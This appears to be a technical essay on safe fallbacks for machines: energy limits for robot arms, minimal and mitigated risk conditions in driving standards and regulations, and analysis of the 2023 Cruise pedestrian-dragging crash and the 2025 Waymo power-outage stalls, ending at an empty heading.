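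Cutting the power to an arm holding up a load is safe only if the mechanical brakes hold, because the motors no longer support the load. A 5 kg load held 0.5 m above a table has 5 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 24.5 J of stored energy, nearly 16 times the chest limit. DGUV lists brake wear among the things that can change contact forces over an arm's life, and recommends inspecting the arm every year. It also requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes, but releasing them under a raised load could bring it down on the trapped person. ISO 10218-2:2025 covers power loss and position holding, according to a summary by iTeh Standards.

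### Bounds from actuator limits

A designer who distrusts the whole dynamics model can fall back on what the motors are physically able to do. If they can push with at most F and the moving mass is at least m, the acceleration can never exceed F/m, whatever program is running. To find the region the arm could reach before it stops, the designer also needs the reaction time t before braking starts and the smallest reliable braking force B. For an arm that moves horizontally at speed v, the distance is at most

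> d = vt + Ft²/(2m) + m(v + Ft/m)²/(2B)

The first two terms cover the reaction time, when the motors may push the wrong way with full force, and the last term covers braking.

Suppose F is 100 N, B is 60 N, t is 0.1 s, and the arm moves at 0.5 m/s. With a mass of 5 kg it could travel 0.41 m, but with 15 kg only 0.25 m, because the lighter arm gains more speed while it malfunctions. At 2 m/s the heavier arm could travel farther, 1.12 m compared with 0.97 m, because its initial kinetic energy matters more. The worst mass is always at one end of the range, so the designer needs both the smallest and the largest possible masses.

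The bound holds despite errors in the arm's friction, joint coupling and software, but it fails if the payload exceeds 15 kg or the brakes are weaker than 60 N. It is also loose, because an arm moving at 0.5 m/s needs at most 8 cm to stop if its motors merely stop pushing during the reaction time. Keeping people 41 cm away would rule out many tasks that arms and people do together.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a program that avoids some of this caution by allowing contact. It uses reachability analysis to verify, for each type of contact, that the arm's kinetic energy is below the pain and injury thresholds of the body part touched. It does not need to know the arm's path in advance, so it suits arms controlled by a learned program. In experiments, the arm stayed within the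 contact limits and performed significantly better than with existing methods.

### Objections to energy limits

Passivity proofs usually treat time as continuous, but digital controllers act at intervals. Suppose the motors imitate a spring of 10,000 N/m and the controller updates their force every 10 ms. A person pushes the arm 10 mm into this spring at 0.5 m/s and lets it come back at the same speed. On the way in, each force is out of date and too low, so the person puts in only 0.25 J. On the way out, the force is too high, and the arm returns 0.75 J. Sampling alone has added 0.5 J, more than the limit for a trapped chest. With updates every 1 ms, the surplus falls to 0.05 J. A tank can count this surplus exactly, because the motors hold each force constant for one interval, so the work is the force times the measured change in position. But the controller can calculate this work only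 after the interval ends, so the tank needs a reserve, and delayed sensor signals increase the reserve it needs.

Califano and colleagues object that a full tank permits harmful motion, because passivity requires only that the energy be finite. An arm with 1,000 J in its tank is formally passive, but it could release much of that energy in one violent movement. Zanella and colleagues remark that a tank which never runs low has no effect on the commands, which makes the method little more than a trick for proving passivity. Engineers can respond by filling the tank only to the contact limit, capping how far braking can refill it, and limiting the power it may deliver. Califano and colleagues then ask why a designer should use a tank to restore the passivity of a controller that is already safe. One answer is that tracking the energy is useful even to a designer who does not care about passivity,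 and Califano and colleagues themselves suggest using tanks mainly to observe energy and power.

A limit on kinetic energy also does not limit how hard an arm presses. Benzi and colleagues add back to the tank any energy that the arm loses to its surroundings, so that a collision does not deplete it. An arm that slowly squeezes a trapped hand has almost no kinetic energy, and its tank refills as fast as it drains, so the force can rise to the motors' maximum. The arm is then no longer passive at the point of contact, because it can keep giving out energy while its tank stays full. Without the refilling, it could do no more work on the hand than the energy in the tank allowed. DGUV lists separate monitoring of force or torque, speed and position among the safety functions such robots usually need.

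Position monitoring matters because limiting an arm's energy does not keep it away from an obstacle. With 0.1 J of kinetic energy, a 10 kg arm moves at 0.14 m/s and can reach something a metre away in about seven seconds. An energy limit supports the claim that a collision will be mild. That is enough if a padded gripper might hit someone's forearm, but not if the arm is holding a needle, which can injure with very little energy, or reaching towards a pan of hot oil.

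Some machines need a continuing supply of energy. Califano and colleagues mention walking robots, which need new energy with each step. A hovering drone is a harder case, because its rotors use power even when it stays still. If they draw 150 W and the tank holds 1,000 J, the tank is empty after about seven seconds and the drone falls. A supervisor program can refill the tank, but then safety depends on the supervisor's rules. The designer can instead exclude the power used for hovering and limit only the energy the drone may deliver to things it touches. This can make contact gentler, but it provides no evidence that the drone will stay in the air.

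### Energy limits for learned policies

An energy tank works regardless of how a program chose its command, so it can restrict a learned policy even during training. Zanella and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning program that learned to do its task within a set energy limit. The tank enforced that limit throughout, however well the program had learned.

*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) combines an energy tank with a policy that chooses smooth movements instead of individual motor commands. The policy adjusts a small set of weights that define a path, an impedance controller follows the path, and the tank limits the energy and power of the interaction. The paper reports tests in simulation and on a Franka Panda arm, which had to push a box and slide an object through a maze. Both tasks involve sudden changes of contact,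 which are hard to model. They are good tests of whether an arm can work within an energy limit, but neither measures the force on a person.

Learning also makes it harder to choose the size of the tank. Zanella and colleagues point out that the energy a task needs depends on the commands. Before training, nobody knows which commands the policy will settle on. A tank that holds too much energy restricts nothing, but one that holds too little can cut off the policy halfway through a lift, and the arm then needs a separate controller or working brakes to hold the load.

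## Minimal risk conditions in driving standards and law

A robot arm that loses power can rest on its mechanical brakes. The rules for automated cars also require a standstill when the driving system cannot continue the trip. Either the system or a person has to stop the car, preferably somewhere out of the way. The rules differ in who has to do this, where the car may stop, and how much of the car is assumed to still work.

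An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that steers, brakes, accelerates and monitors the road in place of a driver. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions its manufacturer says it can handle, such as motorways in dry weather. If the car leaves that domain or an important part fails, it needs a fallback.

### Who has to stop the car

Regulators take much of their vocabulary from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. J3016 defines the fallback as the response to a failure that affects driving, or to leaving the operational design domain. A person who performs the fallback can keep driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but an automated driving system (ADS) that performs it must bring the car to that condition.

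| Level | Who performs the fallback | Where the system drives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A person, who may look away from the road but must be ready to take over | In its operational design domain |
| 4 | The ADS | In its operational design domain |
| 5 | The ADS | Wherever a human driver could reasonably drive |

J3016 includes an example of a fault in the car itself, in which a tie rod, which connects the steering to a front wheel, breaks while a Level 3 system is driving in slow traffic. The person feels the car pull to one side, takes over and steers it onto the shoulder, whether or not the system has asked for help. This fallback needs no computer model, but it needs an alert person and a car that still steers well enough to reach the shoulder. At Level 4, the ADS has to detect the pull and handle it without a person's help.

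The definition of "minimal risk condition" has changed. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives J3016's definition at the time, a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. The 2021 edition of J3016 added that the condition must be stable and stopped. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records a similar change by the British standards body. Its January 2020 definition required a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", while its June definition required a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The later wording is easier to satisfy. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway because its sensors have failed could meet it, since the car is stopped and may be safer than if it had kept driving, but the likelihood of a collision has not been minimised.

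The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes two meanings of "minimal risk condition". The attainable condition is the best the car can reach given the limits of the ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected condition is the best it could reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. If an ADS cannot change lanes after losing a side camera, but the brakes and steering work and the shoulder is free, the attainable condition is a stop in the lane and the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. J3016's definition corresponds to the attainable condition, although people often use the term to mean the expected one. A manufacturer can therefore meet the J3016 definition with a system that is capable of very little.

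Both meanings allow for a damaged vehicle. If the brakes have lost half their force, the expected condition is whatever a competent ADS could still reach with the remaining half. But the definition does not give the ADS an estimate of its remaining braking force, and without one the ADS may choose a stopping place it cannot reach.

### Ten seconds for the driver

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) describes its Regulation No. 157 as the first regulatory step for an automated driving system in traffic. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, which steers the car and controls its speed for long periods while a driver stays ready to take over. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later one allows up to 130 km/h.

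When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over (a transition demand) and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights, slows the car in its lane and stops. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder only for very short periods, for instance to get the driver's attention or after a severe failure.

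The limit of 4 m/s² caps deceleration, which protects the passengers and the traffic behind. The regulation sets no minimum deceleration for the manoeuvre, so it does not guarantee a stopping distance. At 130 km/h a car travels 361 m in ten seconds and needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s². That deceleration requires a friction coefficient of about 0.41. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, the system can command 4 m/s², but the car decelerates at less than 1 m/s² and needs 665 m to stop.

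A ten-second wait is reasonable when the reason for the demand is a motorway exit ahead. If a tyre has burst, however, the primary controller spends those ten seconds driving with a dynamics model that measurements have just contradicted. Regulation No. 157 therefore lets the system start the manoeuvre at once after a severe failure of the lane-keeping system or the vehicle, such as a brake fault or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. It also allows for the possibility that the system may then be unable to meet the regulation's requirements. In that case, the system should still aim for a safe handover to the driver, who gets less warning than usual.

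### Kinds of stop

Stopping in the lane requires steering and some way of locating the lane, while a straight stop requires less. The standard ISO 23793-1 on minimal risk manoeuvres (ISO, 2024) distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder, and gives control strategies and tests for the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. It does not cover how to detect that a manoeuvre is necessary.

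The stops form a series in which each needs more of the car than the one before:

| Stop | What it needs | A fault that can rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Brakes, and a road that stays straight for long enough | Loss of braking force |
| In the lane | Also steering and the position of the lane | A broken tie rod |
| On the shoulder | Also a lane change, and knowledge that the shoulder is free | A blind side sensor |
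| At an exit or in a parking place | Also several minutes of almost normal driving | Any fault that is getting worse |

When the steering model has failed, the safety of stopping in a straight line depends heavily on speed. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, a car that goes straight on drifts sideways by s²/(2 × 1,000) metres after s metres. If it brakes at 4 m/s² from 60 km/h, it stops after 35 m and has drifted 0.6 m, so a car 1.8 m wide that started in the middle of a 3.5 m lane is still inside it. From 130 km/h at the same braking rate, it drifts 13 m and leaves the lane.

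*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions to handle the different ways a system can degrade. The Airbus control laws are similar in that they drop the protections whose sensors have failed. The hierarchies also have the same weakness, because the ADS must identify what has failed before it can choose a stop that doesn't depend on it. In the braking example, the deceleration reading was not enough to identify the cause, and if the cause is ice, the shoulder is also harder to reach.

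### Fully automated vehicles in the EU

A vehicle without a driver has nobody to answer a transition demand. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving the driving systems of such vehicles, defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road, and should again aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², except in severe failures. It may resume driving only after the system's self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone.

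Stopping in "the safest possible place" requires more of the ADS than Regulation No. 157 does, because the ADS has to compare places and predict which it can reach. It makes that prediction with the dynamics model, so if the model has failed, the ADS can still stop but can no longer rank the places reliably.

An amendment of March 2026 deals with automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year in the EU under a scheme for small series. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts the limit for valet parking and adds technical requirements:

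- The car may drive at no more than 30 km/h, and the manufacturer has to set the actual limit to suit the car park.
- The car must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its direction of travel.
- After a recognised misuse or recognised damage, the car must go directly to the minimal risk condition.
- If the car only appears to leave its operational design domain, for example because of a temporary localisation error, and the system then confirms that it is inside, it may continue immediately.

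Because the speed is low, a manufacturer can make cautious assumptions about friction. On dry concrete with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car can stop from 30 km/h in 4.4 m. On ice it needs 35 m, which is too much for most car parks, but from 10 km/h it needs only 3.9 m. A manufacturer could therefore choose a speed at which the car stops in time even on ice, whereas the car on the open road in the braking example would have had to keep 204 m clear. Ramps are an exception, because a car with a friction coefficient of 0.1 cannot slow down at all on a ramp that falls by 10%. The tests in the amendment include an object on a downward ramp, and the manufacturer has to plan for ramps when it chooses paths and speeds.

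The damage rule is right to stop the primary controller from carrying on as normal after a collision, because a car that has hit a pillar may have a bent wheel or a leaking brake line that its model does not account for. The damaged car still has to brake, and the amendment provides separate evidence about its braking by requiring dual-mode vehicles, which people can also drive, to meet the ordinary UN rules on steering and brakes. Under UN Regulation No. 13-H, a passenger car must still decelerate by at least 2.44 m/s² with its secondary brakes after a failure in the main system, which gives a braking distance of about 14 m from 30 km/h on a surface with good grip. A claim based on this figure does not depend on the ADS's own model of the brakes, so it can still hold when measurements contradict that model. It fails if the collision damaged both brake circuits. The damage rule also covers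 only damage that the car recognises.

The localisation rule is harder to judge. If a reading places the car outside the car park, either the car is outside or the localisation is wrong. The rule treats the reading as a false alarm if a later one puts the car back inside. This keeps cars from stopping on ramps because of a flickering signal, and unnecessary stops have their own risks. But the later reading is weak confirmation if it relies on the same faulty map or wall markers, because it can repeat the error, as Hitomi's fault check did. The amendment allows the car park's infrastructure to help with localisation and requires the manufacturer to ensure that this information is available and secure, so the car's fallback can depend partly on that infrastructure.

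### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

UN Regulation No. 185 is broader than these rules, covering automated driving systems in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the regulation's text as document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved it at its 22–26 June 2026 session, together with a parallel global technical regulation for countries that are not party to the treaty behind UN Regulations, such as the United States.

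Regulation No. 185 is not yet law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force was expected in roughly a month, but the formal notice by the United Nations (2026) gives the treaty's parties six months to object. The Secretary-General notified them on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of them declare their disagreement by 30 January 2027. It then enters into force on the date of adoption, except in countries that have objected or have announced that they will not apply it from that date. A workshop on implementing the regulation nevertheless met for the first time on 15 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' (2026) summary of the working papers.

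The regulation replaces the minimal risk condition with a "mitigated risk condition". The change reached the annexes late, when a May 2026 proposal replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Mitigated risk is a weaker claim, so it is easier to defend after a fault. An engineer can support it by comparing the stop only with driving on, whereas showing that the risk was minimal would require comparing the stop with every other stop the car could have reached, which takes a good model of the damaged car.

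In draft guidance, a car in this condition is fully stopped with its parking brake on, and its hazard lights may be flashing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking place as examples. It also explains that the driving requirements specify when the car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the final state is. Those depend on the situation and on what the system can do, much as in J3016's attainable condition.

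The regulation distinguishes ADSF-1 features, which can call on a human fallback user, from ADSF-2 features, whose fallback needs no such person. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stating explicitly that an ADSF-1 feature must also go to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time to hand over or the handover fails. This rule would help when a tyre bursts, because someone who was just reading is poorly prepared to take over a car that handles strangely. Experts have not settled how the two types should differ. In April they removed an explanation of the differences from the draft guidance because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the group had not fully explored them.

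### Failures and the safety case

The regulation's driving rules cover nominal, critical and failure situations. For failures, it leaves much of the detail to the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the ADS is safe in its operational design domain. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

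The manufacturer therefore largely decides whether a stop under a failed vehicle model is covered. A good safety case might list a 50% loss of braking force among the foreseeable failures, show how the ADS detects it, and prove that the car always keeps enough space to stop with the remaining half. Another might assume working brakes throughout the fallback. An authority can question the second safety case, but that case doesn't clearly fail any fixed numerical requirement like the 2.44 m/s² for secondary brakes.

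Two responses to the January 2026 draft of the global counterpart disagree about safety cases. Consumer Reports (2026) wants independent experts or the agency to examine them in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, because otherwise the documents could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objects that the safety-case rules regulate a company's internal processes, and asks for objective, measurable requirements. A measurable fallback requirement, such as stopping within a given distance with one brake circuit disabled, is easy to check but covers only the failures someone thought to test. A safety case can cover more failures, but its value depends on who reviews it.

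The Alliance also criticises the requirement that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". It argues that an absolute ban does not account for hidden road users or the physics of stopping distances, and prefers a standard of unreasonable risk. The example of the car behind the lorry on a slippery road partly supports this objection, since no controller could have avoided the crash once the planner had assumed good grip. But the planner's earlier choice of speed and following distance was also driving behaviour, and excusing every physically unavoidable collision would remove a reason to plan for poor grip.

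The draft also requires a car to stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. Such a rule would have forbidden the movement in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. The Alliance points out that there may be no such agent nearby. The rule could also keep a car somewhere unsafe, such as a railway crossing, if the collision happened there.

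### Stops that nobody has to report

Once vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must report certain events, including an ADS's failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. On 26 April 2026, SAE submitted a comment on how to interpret this requirement. As GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the comment, the regulatory text does not require a report when the car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define, or when it gets into conflicts with other traffic on the way to the stop.

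Later changes did not close this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs's list, the amendments the UN working party adopted in May mostly concern numbering, wording and brackets, and none addresses unsafe stopping places. In July the experts revised the guidance on failures to achieve the condition. They added the case in which the ADS does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes, and removed the provisions on the chosen stopping place. They postponed until the next phase of work the question of what to do when the stopping place may have contributed to a collision.

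A serious crash would still have to be reported under the separate thresholds for injuries and damage. On SAE's reading, near misses would go unreported, such as when a car stops just past a blind bend and every other driver manages to avoid it, or when a car pulling over to the kerb forces a cyclist to swerve. These events are especially informative about a fallback whose model has failed. If a damaged car stops 40 m beyond the place it had selected, it has reached a mitigated risk condition, but its prediction was wrong.

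SAE's reading has a practical argument behind it, since manufacturers cannot consistently report unsafe places if nobody has defined them. The July guidance instead makes the definition depend on the safety case, so two manufacturers could treat the same stop differently. In another comment from the same day, published in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE itself said that both feature types must aim for a safe location when the car leaves its operational design domain. If manufacturers must aim for a safe location, reporting their failures would be the natural way to find out how often they succeed. Consumer Reports proposes something close to this for the United States. It wants crash reports to state whether the ADS had started a minimal risk condition, along with the distance driven, so that regulators can calculate rates.

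In September 2026 Canada proposed replacing the term "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and requiring the automated driving system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it. If the selection were recorded, an investigator could compare the intended stop with the actual one. The same month, the United Kingdom submitted a list of open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what obligations follow it. The group that will handle these questions has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments, about two years after the regulation could take effect.

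## The Cruise crash, the Waymo outage and whether stopping is safe

Under the driving rules, the fallback ends when the car stops. Two incidents in San Francisco show opposite ways this can go wrong. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then started moving again with her underneath. In December 2025, driverless cars run by Waymo stayed stopped in the road during a power cut and blocked an ambulance and fire crews.

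### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) released an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) merged the timelines of the two documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Cruise paid for both and redacted much of the technical analysis, so Koopman advises readers to assume that the documents present the company as favourably as possible.

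At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Time from impact | Speed of the Cruise car | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 5.5 mph | The pedestrian steps into the road. |
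| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. The car is about 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her. |
| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right. |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her. |
| 0.23 s | Slowing | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | 0 | The car stops. |
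| 1.83 s | Rising to at most 7.7 mph | The car starts to pull over and drags her along. |
| 5.8 s | Not stated | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 s | 0 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet farther on. |

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by the type of object and the side of the car that was hit. It registered a less severe side collision, so it began a manoeuvre meant to take the car out of traffic. It would have made an emergency stop if it had registered a frontal collision.

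The software tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her, then repeatedly lost track of her. Just before the Cruise car hit her, she was so close to it that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

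The software was also wrong about the car's position. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled that lane's edge. Exponent lists the map error as a contributing factor and the false side collision as the root cause. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

The pullover was a fallback for use after a collision, and it was safe only if nobody was in the way or underneath the car. The software assessed this using the same faulty track that had produced the wrong diagnosis. A left-side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

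The software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so losing track of what she was did not affect the choice of manoeuvre. It could have treated her position the same way. The broken track was consistent with her being in front of the car or beside it, so a cautious rule would have kept the car stopped, which was safe in both cases.

A check designed for faults in the car ended the dragging. The trapped pedestrian prevented the wheels from turning normally, and after four seconds the difference between the left rear wheel and the others was large enough that the software registered a malfunction and stopped the car. The wheel sensors did not depend on the lidar track, which is the advantage of using a different kind of sensor, but the software still had not detected a person. According to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet without this check.

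Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to install software that keeps the car stationary after a collision of this kind, though the car still has to recognise one. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision it detects, so that less depends on recognising the type of collision. In October the remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move so soon after a collision because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic.

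### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many of these requests that a backlog formed.

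According to a later filing by Waymo (2026) to the state regulator, requests began to rise well above the usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or first responders had to fetch it. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

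*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a fire engine on its way to a fire. More than two hours before the backlog began, firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo car to let other crews in. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

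SFMTA warns that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded. It doesn't report what happened to the ambulance's patient.

Waymo's cars could steer and brake normally, so no dynamics model had failed. The false assumption was that staff would soon answer a car's request for help. This is usually true when cars meet unusual situations one at a time, but the power cut affected hundreds of cars at once. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute and the cars send twelve. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait six minutes. Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so helping the cars in the wrong order could prolong the jam.

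Accounts differ on whether the cars could reach the staff. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact. It also reports Waymo's explanation that the system was overwhelmed, with about 70 remote employees on duty at any time for the whole fleet. Either way, the same power cut created the need for help, delayed that help, and made blocked streets more dangerous, since the fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day.

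Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo director said at a March 2026 hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to ask remote staff about dark signals. The marking gives a car evidence that does not come from its own cameras. But it covers a whole region, where some signals may still work or already have power again, so the car still has to check each one.

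California changed its rules too. The new rules require calls from first responders to be answered within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials issue electronic orders to clear an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Digital Policy Alert reports that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Waymo cars made a traffic jam worse three days later and that the mayor contacted the state about it.

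### Can the machine reach rest?

In the Cruise crash, the car moved when it should have stayed still. During the Waymo outage, cars that had stopped should have moved on. Engineers sometimes defend stopping as the one fallback that needs no model, but that depends on whether the machine can come to rest, whether it is safe when it does, and whether it stays safe.

Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced the inevitable collision state in 2003, and the concept helps with the first. It is a state from which the robot will eventually hit something whatever it does. From any other state the robot can always avoid a collision, so those states form the largest controlled invariant set for the constraint "no collision". The car 20 m behind the lorry was in an inevitable collision state although it had not yet hit anything.

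A program would have to check every possible manoeuvre to calculate these states exactly. Instead, it can check a few, such as braking straight ahead and braking while turning, and treat a collision as inevitable if they all end in one. It then rejects some states from which another manoeuvre would have avoided a collision, but never accepts a state from which a collision is inevitable. This guarantee holds only if the program's model of the robot and its predictions of other objects' motion are both correct.

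The Cruise car entered an inevitable collision state less than a second before the impact. Exponent calculated that, to avoid contact, the software would have had to request braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian landed in the lane. It requested braking half a second later, when the car was about 2 m from her and needed more than 3 m to stop, even on a road with excellent grip. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable, while Koopman stresses that the car could physically have stopped if it had reacted instantly. A planner should not rely on a reaction time of zero, so this difference matters less than it seems.

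Koopman's better objection is about how the car drove in the seconds before the impact. It kept accelerating while the pedestrian crossed its lane. About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding, but the software only checked whether either path would cross the car's own. A slower car would have had more room when she fell in front of it.

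Nobody can guarantee that a robot will never collide with anything, because people may run into a robot that has nowhere to go. Researchers including Fraichard therefore proposed a weaker promise, passive safety: if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. Suppose a car travels at speed v, starts braking after t seconds and decelerates at a, while a person may approach at up to w. The car will be at rest before they touch if the gap between them is at least

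> d = vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a)

The first two terms add up to the car's stopping distance, and the last is how far the person can move before the car stops. At 8 m/s, about the speed of the Cruise car, with t = 0.4 s, a = 7 m/s² and w = 3 m/s, the gap must be 12.4 m. On ice, with a = 1 m/s², it must be 60 m.

Passive safety therefore needs a lower bound on deceleration and an upper bound on how fast others move. The second bound did not hold in the crash, since a person thrown by a car travelling at 21.7 mph can move much faster than 3 m/s. A stricter version, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave others enough time to avoid it once it has stopped. This matters on a motorway, where a lorry may hit the back of a car that has braked hard and stopped.

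An aeroplane cannot stop in the air. A wing's lift is proportional to the square of its speed, so an aeroplane that slows to 70% of its speed at the same angle of attack loses about half its lift. It can come to rest only by landing, which requires control, a runway and enough height to reach it. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic, and its pilots glided it for about 19 minutes to an airfield in the Azores. Doing nothing can still be right for a short time. Air France flight 447 would have rolled only slowly if left alone, but the pilot's inputs caused a stall.

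### Is rest safe, and does it stay safe?

In the notation of the first section, a machine can rest in a state x if some command u gives f(x, u, w) = 0 for every disturbance w in the uncertainty set. For a car on a level road, keeping the parking brake on does this whatever the car weighs.

A hovering drone has no such command, because its thrust must equal its weight exactly. If it turns off its motors at a height of 20 m, it hits the ground two seconds later at about 20 m/s. Repeating the last command does not work either. If the thrust is 2% too low, the drone sinks 10 m in ten seconds. A controller can correct the thrust by measuring the altitude, but the drone's "inaction" then depends on a sensor, working motors and a program that adjusts them. Even if all of these work, the drone can hover only until its battery is empty, so it needs a landing place within reach. (A robot arm that holds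 up a load is an easier case if it has mechanical brakes.)

Whether a car is safe standing still depends mostly on where it is. The Cruise car had stopped on top of a woman, which was dangerous, but any movement would have made things worse. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the impact and asked the remote staff to keep the car still until they had freed her. If the same car had stopped on a level crossing with a train approaching, it would have had to move.

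The Waymo outage shows how a safe stop can become unsafe if it lasts too long. A car that waits ten seconds at a dark signal is driving normally, but after ten minutes it is an obstacle. Passive safety covers only collisions, and a car at rest cannot violate it, so the cars remained passively safe throughout even though an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Smith argues that a pause in an active lane should not count as a minimal risk condition if a human driver would not have paused there.

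A nuclear reactor does not become safe just because it has shut down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of fission continue to decay and give off heat. An approximation by Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner gives this heat as a share of the earlier power:

> P/P₀ = 0.066 [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The table uses a reactor that ran for a year at 3,000 megawatts of heat.

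| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |

A day after a reactor shuts down, its fuel can still boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. But the earthquake also cut off grid power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators, so the operators could not keep the fuel cool and all three cores melted. As in San Francisco, the event that made the fallback necessary also removed what it depended on.

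### When a stop is a sound fallback

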